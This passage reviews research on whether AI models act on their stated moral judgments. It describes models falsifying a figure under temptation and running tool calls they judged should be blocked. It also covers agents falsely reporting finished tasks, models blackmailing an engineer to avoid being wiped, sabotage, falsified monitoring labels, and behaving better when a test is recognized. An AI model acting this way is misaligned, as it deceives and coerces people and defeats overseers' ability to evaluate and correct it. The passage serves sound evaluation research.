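People's answers to questionnaires and scenarios don't match well either. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about values, then had them make choices in scenarios based on Reddit requests for advice. The correlation between the importance of each value in the questionnaire and how often it guided choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Part of the mismatch among people was probably noise, since they gave the same answer to a repeated scenario only 69% of the time.

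The models' choices were far more alike than the people's, with correlations of at least 0.99 between any two models and from −0.79 to 0.98 between two people. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average human choices. A model's choices can therefore match a population's average priorities but reveal little about any particular person's.

### Judging a case and acting in it

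A better comparison uses the same case for the judgment and the choice. For *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 248 scenarios with the help of two language models and gave each scenario to a model in two separate sessions. In one scenario, a hospital will lose a bonus that pays for three jobs unless its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes. In one session, the model is told that it is Dana, the employee who enters the figure, and must pick an option. In the other, it is given the same facts about Dana and asked what she should do.

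OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When it was in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

Each scenario also had a twin without the temptation, because models may answer differently as participants and as observers even when nothing is at stake. Reblitz-Richardson measured the probability that a model would pick the wrong option and calculated

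effect of temptation = (acting − judging, with temptation) − (acting − judging, without it)

Across 136 scenarios in which OLMo-3 was at least sometimes tempted, the probability of the wrong option averaged 0.44 when it acted and 0.26 when it judged. In the twins, the averages were 0.28 and 0.16. The effect of temptation is the difference between these two gaps, (0.44 − 0.26) − (0.28 − 0.16), or about 0.06 (0.054 from the unrounded figures, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 to 0.086). Without the twins, a researcher would have reported a gap of 0.18, about three times as large. Much of the remaining 0.12 may arise because OLMo-3 could reason before judging but had to act immediately.

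The table shows the same effect for five models on a full set of 586 scenarios. Here the models answered with only a letter in both roles, so they couldn't reason before either answer.

| Model | Effect of temptation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.1 | −0.7 to 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.1 | −1.1 to 0.8 |
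| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.9 |

The test could have detected a large effect in any of these models, since telling a model to take the wrong option raised the probability of that option by 50 to 62 points. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI built Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3, respectively, by training the same underlying model to be an assistant. So whether a model acts against its own judgment depends partly on that later training, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

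Asking the same question more than once is important for the same reason as in the kidney studies. Reblitz-Richardson cites an earlier test of nine models by George Strakhov and Claude (Anthropic's model, listed as a co-author). The models chose differently as observers and as agents with tools in 47.6% of 351 pairs. But they answered only once in each role, and their output varied randomly. If a model picks its usual option 80% of the time in both roles, two answers will differ 32% of the time even if the role has no effect. Changing the wording of the judgment question also changed OLMo-3's preferred answer in 30% of scenarios.

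#### When the action is a tool call

In Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, models still acted by picking a letter. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to agentic use in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They asked three open models to allow or block a proposed tool call and, separately, to choose the next call in the same situation. The proposed call would work, but workplace policy forbade it. All three models sometimes judged that the call should be blocked and still favored it over the alternatives.

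To find out why, Chen and colleagues changed the models' internal states. A change that reliably pushed the verdict toward "block" had only 1% to 4% as much effect on the choice of tool as a change aimed directly at that choice. A classifier trained on the models' internal states while they judged could also pick out unsafe cases from their states while they acted, so the models still had the relevant information when they chose a tool. The researchers measured the probability of each tool call without running any, so these results are preferences between actions in a simulated workplace.

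Asking for a verdict first may still be useful despite these results. In one of the models, swapping in an internal state from a matching case strongly shifted the later action if it also changed the written verdict, but hardly at all if the verdict stayed the same. The words a model has already written may therefore influence its action more than the internal state that produced them.

Two other papers describe similar failures in agents. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* reports that models, when asked, often recognize that a command that deletes everything on a computer is dangerous, but may run such commands when acting as agents. *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* found that agents' refusals didn't always match what they did. Researchers therefore need to check the actual files and messages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which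 20 researchers worked with agents that could use email and a computer's command line. In several cases, the agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they hadn't.

#### Reasoning before acting

If models act badly because they act too quickly, letting them think first should help. Reblitz-Richardson had models either reason about what was at stake or restate the situation at similar length. Compared with restating, reasoning lowered the probability of choosing the wrong option by 35 percentage points for Llama and 8 for OLMo-3, whose reasoning usually ran out of space. Reasoning also helped both models when there was no temptation.

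*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion from 4,941 scenarios in which models stated their values and then wrote dialogue. The mismatch between stated values and dialogue persisted even when the models reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced it more than intervening in the reasoning did. The two studies measured different things, and a model that picks the right multiple-choice answer can still write dialogue that conflicts with its stated values.

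Reasoning can also move a model toward the wrong action. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 264 more scenarios in which following a written approval rule would let an absent third party suffer a loss. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to prevent the loss in 54% of cases, but after reasoning it did so in only 25%. In many of the others, it followed the rule or contacted the approver, which wouldn't prevent the loss in time. Reblitz-Richardson reviewed ten of the scenarios and chose to break the rule in nine. A developer who measured only whether the model followed stated rules would have counted the drop from 54% to 25% as an improvement.

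### Training on the test

The best-known agentic test of moral conduct comes from a June 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, they put models from several developers in a fictional company, where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. In one scenario, the model learns that a man named Kyle is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

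Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this behavior largely to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it didn't carry over well to models that could act using tools.

The researchers tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 further on several sets of examples. They measured how often each version misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one.)

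| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

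In the last set, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model advised the user. The model used no tools and faced no dilemma itself. Yet this training improved its results on the agentic test as much as 28 times the amount of training on scenarios that resembled the test.

The results differed more on a separate, automated audit of many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misbehavior on the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone on the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on test-like scenarios.

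A score can therefore stop being informative once developers train on similar cases. A low blackmail rate is some evidence about how a model handles temptation in general, but after such training it may show only that the model has learned to handle this kind of scenario.

The success of the advice data also suggests that training on text can improve actions, and that what the text teaches matters more than the presence or absence of tools. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

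Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical final training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. This is another reason not to judge a model only by its answers to familiar cases.

#### Do better answers go with better actions?

Kutasov and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence that written answers can predict simulated actions. They trained experimental models on documents about the constitution, then asked them open-ended questions about their values and ran them through the blackmail test. Models whose answers fitted the constitution better also tended to do better on the blackmail test.

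These models were versions of the same model, trained on different amounts and mixtures of similar text. More of this training could improve both scores, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age. The correlation can help a developer choose between two versions of a model, but it doesn't show that the same questions would correctly rank models from different companies, or models that learned to give good answers in some other way.

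The same model can answer a question differently depending on its wording. After training, the experimental models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and a difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

### When a model treats the situation as a test

Lynch and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognize a test, test scores overstate their safety.

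This finding is a correlation, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written. When the model examined the emails closely, it might have been more likely both to notice something artificial and to consider the objections to blackmail. The model's written comments are also an imperfect guide to what influenced it.

Artificial scenarios could instead make models look worse than they are. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted the way an AI in such a story would be expected to. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Similarly, people in virtual reality might push a man off a bridge because they know he is an animation.

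Researchers can separate these possibilities by keeping the dilemma the same and varying the signs that it is a test. Reblitz-Richardson did a simple version by telling OLMo-3 that the prompts were an internal safety evaluation. When nothing was at stake, this narrowed the difference between acting and judging by about 1 percentage point. It did not detectably change the effect of temptation (−0.8 points, interval −2.6 to 1.2). But OLMo-3 is much smaller than the models companies use for most agentic work, and being told about a test isn't the same as inferring it from an implausible email.

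After a test is published, it is harder to rule out that a model recognizes it, because newer models may have read about it. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training ended before the blackmail scenario became public. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 had a misbehavior rate of 0% on these tests, but say this doesn't guarantee it is safe in all situations. In 2026, Anthropic also published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI systems, and coached whistleblowers.

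### How far the comparison with people goes

The way a dilemma is presented affects models' answers, as it does people's. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models that process both text and images. Showing a dilemma visually changed the models' decisions and bypassed safety behavior they had shown with text alone. The researchers compare this to intuition overriding careful reasoning, as dual-process theory describes in people. But a picture can also change which facts a model picks up. Some of Sütfeld's participants had trouble telling elderly figures from other adults, and a model that misreads a picture may give a different answer even if its priorities haven't changed.

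Sparse descriptions are also a problem for both people and models. A model given the sentence "the only way to save the five is to push the man" may give some weight to the possibility that pushing won't work, as Shou's readers did. Before interpreting the model's choice, researchers could ask it to estimate how likely each outcome is.

Most explanations for the gap in humans don't apply to AI models. A model has no heart rate to rise as a train approaches, no fear of an electric shock and no £20 to take home. In an agentic test, "pressure" is text about a goal, a reward or a threat. The hot-cold empathy gap is therefore no reason to expect a model to act worse than it says it would. Reblitz-Richardson suggests a simpler explanation for why a model might do so, which is that training teaches models to pursue whatever goal the text gives them.

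Reports of inner conflict are also harder to check in models. According to Harvard's Ash Center, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave ethical dilemmas to versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek. The models rated tragic tradeoffs as very difficult but made the same decision in almost every trial. In Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), Kidd calls their ambivalence "purely superficial". Uniform choices don't prove that it is, since students in the mouse experiment reported a lot of discomfort and 84% of them still made the same choice. The comparison is limited, though, because one student's report predicted nothing about another student, whereas a hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering the same question a hundred times.

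Models are easier than people to test in some ways. A researcher can start a new session for each question, so a model's judgment in one session can't affect its action in another. Researchers can also run all four conditions of the two-by-two design that the footbridge experiments left incomplete. An agent that works with emails and files receives its real tasks as text, so a researcher can copy a real task in full and simulate only the consequences. This isn't possible with a physical situation like the footbridge dilemma.

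### What a benchmark score can support

A score on written dilemmas is direct evidence of how a model answers those dilemmas. Claims about anything else need further tests.

| Claim | Further test it needs |
|---|---|
| The model holds these views consistently | The same dilemmas in different wordings, with the options reordered and several answers to each |
| It would judge new cases similarly | Dilemmas from other writers that its developers didn't use in training |
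| It acts on its judgments | The same cases with tools, a version without the temptation, and a check of what the tools changed |
| Models with better scores act better | Both kinds of test on many models with different training |
| New training made it safer in general | Audits of situations unlike those in the training |
| It acts the same way when nobody is testing it | Copies of real tasks with varying signs of a test, and monitoring of real use |

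Evidence for the first two rows may be nearly enough for an advice chatbot, because its job is to give written answers. But a developer needs evidence for the third row before treating a high score as a reason to let an agent delete files or move money.

Even a perfect result on an agentic test leaves room for rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit of

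*p* = 3 / *n*

After 1,000 runs without misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million. This limit applies to real use only if the test cases are a random sample of the situations the model will face. Running one blackmail scenario 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for that scenario, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a falsified invoice.
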